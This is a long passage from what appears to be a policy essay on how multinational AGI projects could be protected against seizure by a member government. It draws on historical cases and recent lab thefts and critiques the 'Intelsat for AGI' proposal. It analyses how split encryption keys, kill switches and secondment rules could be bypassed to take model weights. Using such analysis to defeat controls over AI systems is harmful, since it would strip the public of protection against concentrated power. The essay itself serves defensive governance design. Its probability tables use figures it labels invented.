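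| Skills no one else has | Probably none, since all crews had the same jobs | Few, since Ghanaians could guard the airport |
| Custody of equipment | NATO owned the planes | Belgium took most of its heavy equipment home |
| Time to find replacements | Days at most | Weeks, because of the missing vehicles |

A prediction based only on each country's share of staff would have been wrong. Equipment made the biggest difference, and it was also why replacement took so long in Rwanda. Two cases can't prove a rule, especially when one was a well-supplied air campaign and the other a small force during a genocide.

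### When the largest member of an AI project begins a seizure

Suppose six governments share an AGI project with 600 staff. The largest member hosts the data centre and has provided 300 people, and the other five have seconded 60 each. The host's president orders the staff to copy the weights and retrain the model to obey him, and the other governments recall their people.

The project has now lost half its staff, but the 300 who remain are enough for the president, who needs perhaps a few dozen people for several weeks. The loss would badly damage the project's research, which he doesn't need.

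A shortage of skilled staff might delay him. Suppose 12 people in the project know how to retrain its largest model and he needs five of them. If six of the 12 are his own citizens, he has enough. If the members had agreed that no country could hold more than four of these posts, he would be one short and would have to hire someone from another lab, train one of his remaining engineers or, later on, use an AI system. The limit would probably delay him by weeks at most.

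The president has the advantage of holding the data centre unless the members plan for this. Recalled engineers can't take it home the way the Belgians took their vehicles. But if each government had kept its part of the encryption key at home, the five could leave the president with files he couldn't read, as long as they also stopped any copy already running.

Delay led to deaths in Rwanda, but here it would help the defenders. Each week that the president spent looking for an engineer or a missing key would give other governments time to cut off his supply of chips or warn his own courts and legislature. A working copy made before anyone noticed would be much more useful to him. He might need only a few hours to make one, far less than the day that Canadian officers sometimes waited for a reply from Ottawa. Like soldiers with caveats, seconded staff should therefore have standing instructions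 to refuse certain requests unless they get permission to agree.

Recalling staff may be a mistake if the other governments have no keys, because engineers who have gone home can't refuse orders or see what their former colleagues are doing. They would do more good by staying as long as it was safe, refusing to help and reporting what they saw.

A partial refusal might be no more effective. Germany's crews in Afghanistan freed others to fly over Libya. Foreign engineers who refused to retrain the model but kept the data centre running would likewise free the president's own engineers to do the retraining. To prevent this, the five governments would have to stop all work that the seizure depended on, even if most of it was harmless in itself.

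### Refusing a lawful request

The same powers can block lawful and urgent action, as the Norwegians at Meymana found. After a mass prison break in Afghanistan in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation because the team needed permission from Paris, according to Canadian officers who spoke to Saideman and Auerswald. An AI project might need to move its weights quickly out of a site under attack, or retrain a model after finding a dangerous flaw, and its members would have good reason to guard both acts closely.

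The number of governments that must approve such an act affects both risks. Suppose each of the six has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a legitimate request or failing to answer in time. If the largest member makes an improper request, suppose each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Approvals needed | Legitimate request fails | Improper request succeeds |
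|---|---|---|
| All six | 26% | 0.03% |
| Five of six | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Four of six | 0.2% | 5.8% |

With these invented figures, letting the project act without one government's approval makes a legitimate request about an eighth as likely to fail, but it makes an improper one about 20 times more likely to succeed. The members might accept approval from five of the six governments for moving encrypted weights to a site agreed on in advance, since the weights would be useless without the keys. They could still require all six to approve changing whom the model obeys, which is seldom urgent because they can switch the model off while they argue.

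## How knowledge left shared projects: Los Alamos, Urenco and UNSCOM

The foreign engineers who could block a seizure would also see much of a joint AI project's work, and some might pass it on. Knowledge leaked from three earlier shared projects: the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs, the European uranium company Urenco, and UNSCOM, the UN body that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s. Leaks are dangerous and also affect seizure directly, because a leader whose model has leaked no longer has exclusive access to it.

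### What Britain took home from Los Alamos

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill combined their countries' atomic programmes in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties or tell them about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. Scientists working on the same research problem could exchange everything they knew, but the committee had to approve any arrangement for sharing the design of large plants.

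About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, where they worked in American-led teams. Britain consented in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan. If it had refused, the president could still have used the bomb by breaking the agreement that required British consent, because the British had no key or code of their own.

In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders said that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. The Americans ended most of it by themselves. Harry Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, then told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946 the McMahon Act made most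 sharing illegal, and few of the members of Congress who voted for it had heard of the Quebec Agreement.

By then the British scientists had gone home knowing much of the bomb's design. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that built Britain's own plutonium bomb and tested it in October 1952. The British had learned much less about the plants that made the plutonium, and they complained that the Americans wouldn't help them build such a plant.

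Britain's best bargaining tool was its uranium ore. Britain and the United States had split new supplies equally since July 1946, and Britain was stockpiling more than it needed while American plants ran short. Arneson lists acquiring that stockpile among the American aims when talks resumed in November 1947. Under the January 1948 deal, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information in nine areas. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted about the bomb's use.

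In this case, a member gained the knowledge through staff it had openly lent. An all-American staff would have slowed the British bomb but deprived Los Alamos of some very able physicists. Governments that lend engineers to an AI project will likewise expect to learn from it. The other members should assume that those engineers will take its methods home, even if the treaty forbids it.

### The spies at Los Alamos

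Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, gave the same knowledge to the Soviet Union. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 while working on the British programme, and two years later Britain sent him to America with its team. At Los Alamos he helped develop the plutonium bomb, and he passed its design to a courier, Harry Gold. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by reading old Soviet messages, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*.

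British officials had doubts about Fuchs before he left for America. One MI5 officer argued that he would be "rather safer in America" because he would find it hard to meet communists there, according to a BBC report on MI5's files. Britain also chose not to tell the Americans much about his past. In a joint AI project, a government that vets its own seconded staff would have a similar reason to play down its doubts, since it would want its people to get the posts.

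Fuchs was one of four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and the other three were Americans. Theodore Hall was a physicist, and David Greenglass was an army machinist who passed information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Oscar Seborer, an army technician, worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and historians identified him only in 2019. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) concludes that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful, because he knew as much about the plutonium bomb as anyone.

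Soviet spying probably brought Moscow's first bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. Without Fuchs, Moscow would have saved less time, but Hall would still have told it about implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was the one spy among two dozen British scientists, a much higher rate than three among more than 2,000 Americans, but one case is weak evidence of how risky foreigners are in general.

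Secrets from the American bomb project also reached Moscow through London. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the project mainly from Britain, because the British and American governments exchanged information. Keeping the British out of Los Alamos would not have closed this route. A joint AI project has to protect its secrets in every member's ministries as well as in its own buildings.

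### Khan and the German drawings

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, through the company Urenco. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. His security clearance was low, but FDO let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo.

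In autumn 1974 Khan spent 16 days at Almelo translating German documents about a newer centrifuge into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and reported him. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975, and two months later he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the authorities had let Khan go because the CIA wanted to keep watching him.

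Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan had also begun selling centrifuge technology abroad, and his customers came to include Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's members had no means of stopping these sales.

Khan was working for a country outside the project, not for a member government. A rule that only citizens of the three member countries could see the designs would have kept him out. An all-Dutch project would have been safer still in one respect, because it would have had no German documents to translate. But citizens of member countries leaked Urenco's technology too. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer who had worked for a contractor to Urenco's German partner, sold centrifuge drawings to Iraq in about 1989, and a German court convicted him of treason ten years later.

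Urenco and its governments later separated the use of a centrifuge from knowledge of how to build one. When the French company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business in 2006, it had to agree that its new plant in France would receive the centrifuges as "black boxes". French staff could run them without seeing the design. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, works on similar terms.

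An AI project could offer its members the same arrangement by letting their officials use the model on the project's computers without holding the weights. The model would leak somewhat more than a sealed centrifuge does, because anyone who collects enough of its answers can use them to train an imitation.

### Inspectors on loan to the UN

The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent and paid for most of its inspectors. They also supplied intelligence that UNSCOM couldn't gather itself, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

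In 1996 UNSCOM's inspectors began to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Several governments helped, including Israel's. UNSCOM ran the operation itself until 1998, when the Americans installed an automated system and took over processing the recordings. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had run the operation, resigned that August and later complained that UNSCOM got little back.

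The United States also ran an operation without telling UNSCOM. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing American government employees and documents, reported that intelligence agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it against the Iraqi military for three years. How the Americans used the results is less clear. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days and hit several units that protected Saddam Hussein. Critics suspected that planners had used the inspectors' work to help choose these targets. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting any country use the commission for spying.

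The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. Iraq had been obstructing inspections for years and had already stopped cooperating, so the spying was only one cause of UNSCOM's collapse. But it seemed to confirm Saddam's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies, and UNSCOM's supporters on the Security Council found it very hard to defend. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. They didn't reach Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after the bombing.

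UNSCOM's information leaked to its most powerful member, the United States, through people and equipment that the US had supplied. An all-American inspectorate would have made this worse, because everything it learned would have gone to Washington. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors directly, which weakened their ties to their governments, but the UN would still have needed its own technicians to find a hidden receiver. Members of an AI project should therefore inspect one another's equipment before it goes into the data centre.

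UNMOVIC's solution would have a drawback in an AI project. Spies can exploit a seconded engineer's tie to a home government, but that tie also protects an engineer who refuses an improper order. Banning all contact with home governments would prevent some spying but would also stop staff from reporting a plot. The project could instead let staff report at any time what they had been asked to do and by whom, while forbidding them to send technical files.

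### Thefts at AI companies

An insider may need little more than a personal cloud account to steal an AI company's technology. In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about its chips and data centres to his own account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was planning a company in China at the time and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

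A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August, for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), and Ding is appealing. An all-American staff would have excluded Ding, but better controls would also have stopped him, since such a feeble theft went on for almost a year.

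In a more recent case, OpenAI found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with trying to intercept conversations there. He had no authority to attend the meetings, which often covered OpenAI's technical progress and its dealings with governments, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights or source code (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

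Alfozan has not yet stood trial. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege he was in contact with the Saudi royal family. His lawyer wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and in December prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody.

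Model weights have leaked as well, though the best-known cases involve companies that had already shared them. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Like Khan, that person worked for an outside firm.

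A seizure usually needs several people to cooperate, but one person can leak. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos at the same time, without knowing about one another. The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. If 600 people can copy a project's most valuable files, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 45 per cent.

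| People with access | All equally likely to leak | Half are foreigners who are twice as likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 45% | 59% |
| 30 | 3% | 4% |

With these invented figures, cutting the number of people from 600 to 30 does far more than removing every foreigner. But it also leaves just 30 people in control of the project's most powerful systems, which is what someone plotting to seize the project would want.

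### What a leak does to exclusive access

Hall explained more than fifty years later that he had feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Fuchs believed that the Soviet Union, as an ally, had a right to know about it. Both men were reacting partly to exclusive access, and a project that kept AGI for one country or a few executives might drive some of its own idealists to leak its secrets.

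The Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly, but it gave Congress and the courts no additional control over the president. It also strengthened Stalin, who was already a dictator. A stolen AI model could have similar effects. If a chief executive is plotting against her own country, a copy held by a foreign intelligence agency helps the legislature and the staff who oppose her only if the foreign government chooses to help them. That government might instead use the copy against its own citizens.

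If an AI system's weights leaked and everyone could download them, anyone with enough computing power could run the system, so no group would have exclusive access. But criminals and terrorists would have the weights too, and nobody could take them back. Forethought recommends that AI developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. This would provide much of a leak's protection against a coup without giving everybody the weights.

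How much a leak helps or harms depends on what gets out.

| What leaks | What the recipient still needs | Effect on exclusive access |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Computing power | Ends it at once for that model |
| Methods | Computing power, data, skilled people and months of training | Ends it slowly, but helps with later models too |
| Knowledge of what the system can do | All of the above | Leaves it in place, but warns others about it |

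Stolen weights are the most immediate danger, but a newer model may make them obsolete within months. Methods last longer and are harder to guard, since an engineer can remember the most important ideas, as Penney did. Methods are most useful to a country that already has large data centres and a skilled workforce. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Fuchs and Hall gave it the design. Pakistan took more than 22 years from Khan's return to its first test, although it could have built a weapon well before then.

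Knowledge of what a system can do is the safest kind to share, and it may be nearly enough to raise the alarm. A member government that knows the project's newest model can design weapons or break into military networks can demand to see who is using it. But this knowledge can also prompt a rival to speed up. Fuchs said in his confession that he had at first meant to tell the Soviets only that work on a bomb was under way (The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*), and even that would have given Moscow a reason to move faster. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred the work without a spy, from the sudden lack of British and American papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

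Members could therefore give one another full reports on capabilities and let several governments, and perhaps their legislatures, use the model without seeing its internals. Methods could go to the researchers who need them, with fewer internal barriers than counterintelligence officers would like, because such barriers slow the work. Almost nobody should be able to copy the weights, which the members could encrypt and divide among themselves. But the head of the project must not be able to withdraw the other members' access, or she will cut it off as soon as she begins a seizure.

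She may try to do this earlier, using a real spy as her excuse. News that a British physicist had spied for Moscow broke while Congress was working on the McMahon Act, and Fuchs's arrest in 1950 ended talks about resuming cooperation. After a theft from an AI project, its leaders could plausibly ask to send the foreign staff home and restrict the best models to a few trusted people.

The host government could make the same request and would be harder to refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A lab that accepts this help may have to give its own government's security services access to the systems that hold the weights, which would make it easier for a president to take the weights. In a multinational project, officers from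 at least two member governments could guard those systems together.

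## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal and the risk of capture by allied members

The philosopher Will MacAskill has worked out in some detail how several governments could share an AGI project without any one of them taking it over. Forethought published his plan, "Intelsat for AGI" (named after the satellite organisation), with a draft treaty on 26 January 2026. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are still worth checking closely because anyone plotting to seize the project would look for the easiest way to get around them.

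### What the plan contains

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are essential to the supply of AI chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train very large models of their own.

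Members would buy equity in the project, and their votes would depend on how much they owned.

| Holder | Equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserve for all countries that follow the rules | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

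MacAskill adds physical controls in case the United States takes over the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for them. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require six founders to agree. The version with footnotes, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to do this.

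The plan relies much more on keys and switches than on the nationality of the staff. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, so most engineers would be ordinary company employees. MacAskill mentions foreign researchers as talent that their governments could withhold, and the draft treaty does not provide for secondment. An American contractor would still be subject to orders like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic.

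MacAskill expects a coalition to resist dictatorship because its members will fear one another and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. In a companion essay for Forethought, he and Rose Hadshar add that if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But they also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project, which is still a lot of potential support for an authoritarian who wins an election.

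Members' fear of one another is a weaker safeguard when some of them are close allies. Members that trust one another enough may be able to take control of the project together, which may be called bloc capture.

### What the United States could decide alone

The draft treaty contains fewer safeguards than MacAskill's summary of the plan. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the separate approval by six founders, the kill switches and the divided weights. These omissions may be oversights in a rough draft, but they greatly affect who could seize the project.

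The treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of contractor, limits on the model's values, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. Because the list doesn't include hiring and dismissal, the American representatives could replace the project's head of security by themselves, while the contractor would hire and dismiss the engineers. The list also omits the storage of weights and the choice of key-holders. Unless the treaty required the weights to be divided, an American majority could decide to store the next model's weights undivided.

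Enforcing the treaty is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, but this rule protects the United States. The other members can hold at most 48 per cent of the votes, so they could never enforce the treaty against it on their own.

The rule on company equity could give the United States two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer and their equity carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent. If the reserve of 10 points didn't vote either, the American share would be 52 of 67, or 78 per cent, and the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points.

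If unsold equity carried no votes, the same thing would happen at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 points, and the United States could amend the treaty alone. The treaty could prevent this by counting company equity in the total without letting anyone vote it, but requiring the approval of six founders would be a stronger safeguard.

The original Intelsat handled this better. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans normally needed some European votes. For some important decisions, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of only those three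 countries. The negotiators evidently considered which countries would vote together as well as how many votes each had.

Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously, so its rules were rarely tested in a serious dispute. The rules also changed in the allies' favour. The agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent, partly because everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. MacAskill's treaty would allow up to five years after AGI before a permanent agreement replaced it. If the American lead grew during that time, Washington would have less reason to give up its majority.

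### The bloc that needs one more key

If decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founding governments, any four can prevent it by refusing. A president who wanted to decrypt them would need five other governments to collude, and no American lab has a comparable barrier today.

If the Five Eyes acted together, they would need only one more founder to reach six, and the four founders outside the alliance could stop them only if all four refused. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements make a joint project easier to run, but they also make correlated loyalty more likely.

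Suppose each founder would join a seizure with a probability of 0.2. If all nine decided independently, the chance that six or more would join is about 0.003. If the Five Eyes decided as one, the chance would be

0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 0.118,

where the part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the other four would join them. That is about 38 times as high, though no government has become any more willing to take part.

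An American president who has decided to attempt a seizure needs the support of five of the other eight founders. His chance of getting it is about 1 per cent if they all decide independently, but 59 per cent if the other Five Eyes countries always follow him.

In practice, allies don't always follow the United States. Britain and Australia joined its invasion of Iraq in 2003, while Canada and New Zealand stayed out. If each of the other Five Eyes governments had a 50 per cent chance of joining the president and the remaining four founders stayed at 20 per cent, he would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. Even partial loyalty within the alliance would therefore weaken the protection considerably.

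The president might also get a sixth key more easily than these figures imply. Germany, Japan and South Korea all host American troops. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that America's East Asian allies rely on it to defend them against China, and doubts that they could easily replace that protection. The president could threaten to withdraw protection from several allies and would need only one to give in. He could also describe the request as an urgent defensive measure, so that the government handing over its key didn't realise it was helping with a seizure.

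### Weights in use and the power of the host state

Dividing the weights protects them only in storage. A data centre must decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A president could wait until six founders had approved an ordinary deployment and then send agents into a building where the model was running. Some chips have protected areas, but these might not stop engineers with physical access to the hardware. The smallest group that could take the weights this way is one government and the engineers it needs.

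Swift, the cooperative through which banks send one another payment messages, has already had this problem with its data. Its headquarters are in Belgium, but it also had a main computer hub in Manassas, Virginia. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding Swift's records. It used secret subpoenas that no judge reviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*. Out-Law explains that each of Swift's data centres held a copy of every message as a backup, so a demand to the American one covered transactions in more than 200 countries.

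Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's data protection authority concluded that Swift had broken Belgian law by complying, as The Register's *US violated world's privacy with secret SWIFT checks* (2006) reported. By then the Treasury had been receiving the records for almost five years. Swift later stopped storing messages sent within Europe at its American centre, and Washington had to negotiate an agreement with the European Union to keep receiving them. Moving the data gave the Europeans a say in the programme, which Belgian law had not done. The American centre must still answer subpoenas for the data it holds, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

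In 2012 Swift came under pressure from two allies at once to stop serving Iranian banks. In January, American lawmakers proposed legislation that would target Swift and its board if it kept serving Iranian banks under sanctions, according to Treasury & Risk's *Swift Halts Services to Iran Banks* (2012). In March, the European Union ordered Swift to cut off about 30 of these banks. Swift's chief executive called the cutoff "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" but said the EU's decision forced Swift to act, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

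*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that states can use global networks as weapons. Lawfare's summary of the paper describes two effects. In the "panopticon" effect, a state uses a network to gather information, as the Treasury did with Swift's records. In the "chokepoint" effect, it cuts others off from the network, as happened to the Iranian banks. A host state could do both to a joint AI project, by reading what other members ask the model and blocking their access. Neither government seized Swift, and both had lawful purposes, such as tracing terrorists' money, but each got a jointly owned body to obey it without winning a vote of the body's members.

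Swift's backup copies also show a problem with MacAskill's plan to spread out the data centres. If the same model runs in nine countries, no single government can take all the computers, but each has a chance to take the weights. The project could reduce this risk by running its newest model at only two or three sites and offering the other members remote access.

An American president seizing the project might not need its computers abroad. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. If its data centres were larger in the same proportion, the American half alone would have 1.5 to 5 times the computing power that the leading project would otherwise have had. The treaty would also have stopped other members from training rival models.

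### What a kill switch adds

Kill switches are a better defence against a bloc than divided weights if any one founder can use them. Suppose again that a president begins a seizure and the other Five Eyes governments follow him, and that each of the remaining four founders has an independent 20 per cent chance of cooperating. He has a 59 per cent chance of getting the sixth key, because he needs only one of them to provide it. His chance of keeping the data centres running is 1 in 625, because all four must leave their switches alone.

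Soldiers could disable a switch that works by sending a signal to an American data centre by cutting the cable. It would be safer if the model could run only with permission that key-holders abroad had to keep renewing, because cutting the cable would then shut it down. The host's engineers might still remove the device that checks for permission, so the members would need to build it into the chips or keep their own people on site.

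Even a perfect switch would work only on the project's own data centres. The draft treaty limits training large models elsewhere, but not running them. If the president's agents copied the weights before anyone reacted, they could run the model on an American cloud company's computers, where the foreign switches would have no effect.

A switch that any founder can use could also be triggered by mistake or used for blackmail. If each of nine founders had a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 9 per cent. The members could tolerate that risk if the switch only paused the computers for a few days, but probably not if it destroyed them.

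MacAskill concedes in his footnotes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would have to concede less under this version, but a president would keep the American share whatever the others did, and that share would be about half the chips if ownership followed equity.

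### Could the project ignore its own rules?

In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar object that the project could ignore its checks once it was powerful enough. That objection applies here too. A treaty can require that the model not be loyal to one country, but a government that already has the model may see little reason to obey the treaty.

Keys and switches don't depend on anyone's goodwill, so they can protect a model whose weights the founders have already divided. A president who ignored a vote would still need the keyholders to decrypt the file. But each new model starts out whole on the computers that trained it, and someone has to encrypt it and hand out the parts. A contractor under pressure from its own government could keep a copy. The founders would therefore need their own engineers at the training site from the first day of each run, which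 the plan doesn't provide for.

Another reply is that other governments could punish a member that broke the agreement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop supplying it with chips or chipmaking equipment. That threat might deter a president from attempting a seizure, but carrying it out would not stop one, because he would already have the chips he needed.

Outside pressure might constrain a multinational project less than a national one. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that outsiders could keep a balance of power by threatening a leading country with war or a loss of chip supplies. They think this is somewhat less likely to work against a coalition, which would have greater military strength and could include the whole supply chain. A multinational project may therefore be harder to seize but more dangerous if a bloc does seize it.

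The objection is weaker if AI improves more gradually, because other countries would then have longer to respond before the project became too strong for them. MacAskill now thinks it somewhat more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly. He also sees this as a reason to doubt that the world needs an international project at all.

### Making the bloc need more partners

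The founders could make capture by a bloc harder by changing who must agree to decrypt the weights. The table still assumes that the Five Eyes act as one, and that the bloc and each other founder have a 0.2 probability of joining a seizure. It also assumes that each founder has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to approve a legitimate request in time.

| Approval needed to decrypt the weights | Seizure succeeds | Legitimate request fails |
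|---|---|---|
| Six of nine founders | 11.8% | 0.06% |
| Seven of nine | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Six of nine, including two from outside the Five Eyes | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Eight of twelve, after adding three founders from outside the Five Eyes | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| All nine | 0.03% | 37% |

On these invented figures, requiring two founders from outside the Five Eyes protects the project as much as raising the threshold to seven would, but legitimate requests fail only about an eighth as often. Secret sharing allows such rules, as in Anderson's example of the ministers and generals.

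Adding three founders is slightly better on both counts. It does not have to expose the project's secrets, because a country could hold part of the encryption key without sending staff or seeing the model. Under Shamir's method, one part reveals nothing about the full key.

The drawbacks are mainly political. New key-holders could demand favours in return for their consent, and the United States would have to accept that countries it trusted less could help to block its plans. A larger group would also take longer to reach agreement. The original Intelsat took only two years to set up, partly because the United States negotiated with a small number of allies and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc.

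The four founders outside the Five Eyes could also lower the risk by agreeing to decide together. A bloc that needs to win over any one of four independent governments succeeds 11.8 per cent of the time. If the four act as one, the bloc has to win over all of them at once, and its chance of success falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Correlated loyalty helps the defenders here because the plotters need only one more partner. For a different reason, MacAskill similarly suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, so that they can bargain harder and be a more meaningful check on American power.

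None of these rules would protect weights that a host state takes while the model is running. To guard against that, the members would have to limit where the newest models run and keep the power to shut them down. They could also put the most sensitive work in a founding country with a small army and few data centres of its own, because such a country would have more trouble using what it took. The United States would probably object, and electricity might cost more there.

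### Other ways to share a project

Most other proposals ask less of the United States. Belfield describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading AI companies, with data centres inside the United States under American security. The allies would probably be consulted, but the American government would make the decisions. Belfield expects this to be less prone to misuse than a purely national project, because the United States would need money, chips and researchers from allies that could withdraw. But an operation can continue without a reluctant ally, especially once it has the equipment it needs. The AWACS flights over Libya continued after Germany withdrew from them.

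Under the model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom hopes that powerful investors everywhere would then defend the companies' property rights against a government that tried to take them over. Spreading data centres across several countries would make a takeover harder, and as a last resort other governments could seize the ones on their own soil. He also mentions a system that would remotely disable important chips if enough parties agreed. The steel case suggests that the companies might win a property rights case in court, but too late to stop someone from copying the weights.

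Hastings-Woodhouse's report is about a project run by the American government alone. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. A separate division would plan for emergencies, including the theft of model weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The board could restrain the project's managers, but its members might have to refuse the president while living under the same government.

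| Proposal | Who makes most decisions | What another government could do to stop a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The American majority | Withhold its key or use a kill switch |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The American government | Withdraw money, staff and supplies |
| Bostrom's open investment model | Company directors, under the host state's laws | Vote its shares, seize data centres on its soil and perhaps help disable chips |
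| Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | Project leaders and a board created by Congress | Nothing within the project |

Of the plans in this group, MacAskill's gives foreign governments the strongest powers, provided they get what his summary describes and not what his draft treaty does. Belfield discusses a further safeguard that could fill one of the plan's gaps in a separate proposal on chips. The chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which gives each party a veto. If engineers could extend this to smaller jobs, a president who took the weights while they were in use still could not retrain the model on the project's chips. He would need chips without the lock, so the protection would depend on how many of those remained in his country.

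## Staff nationality when AI systems do most of the work

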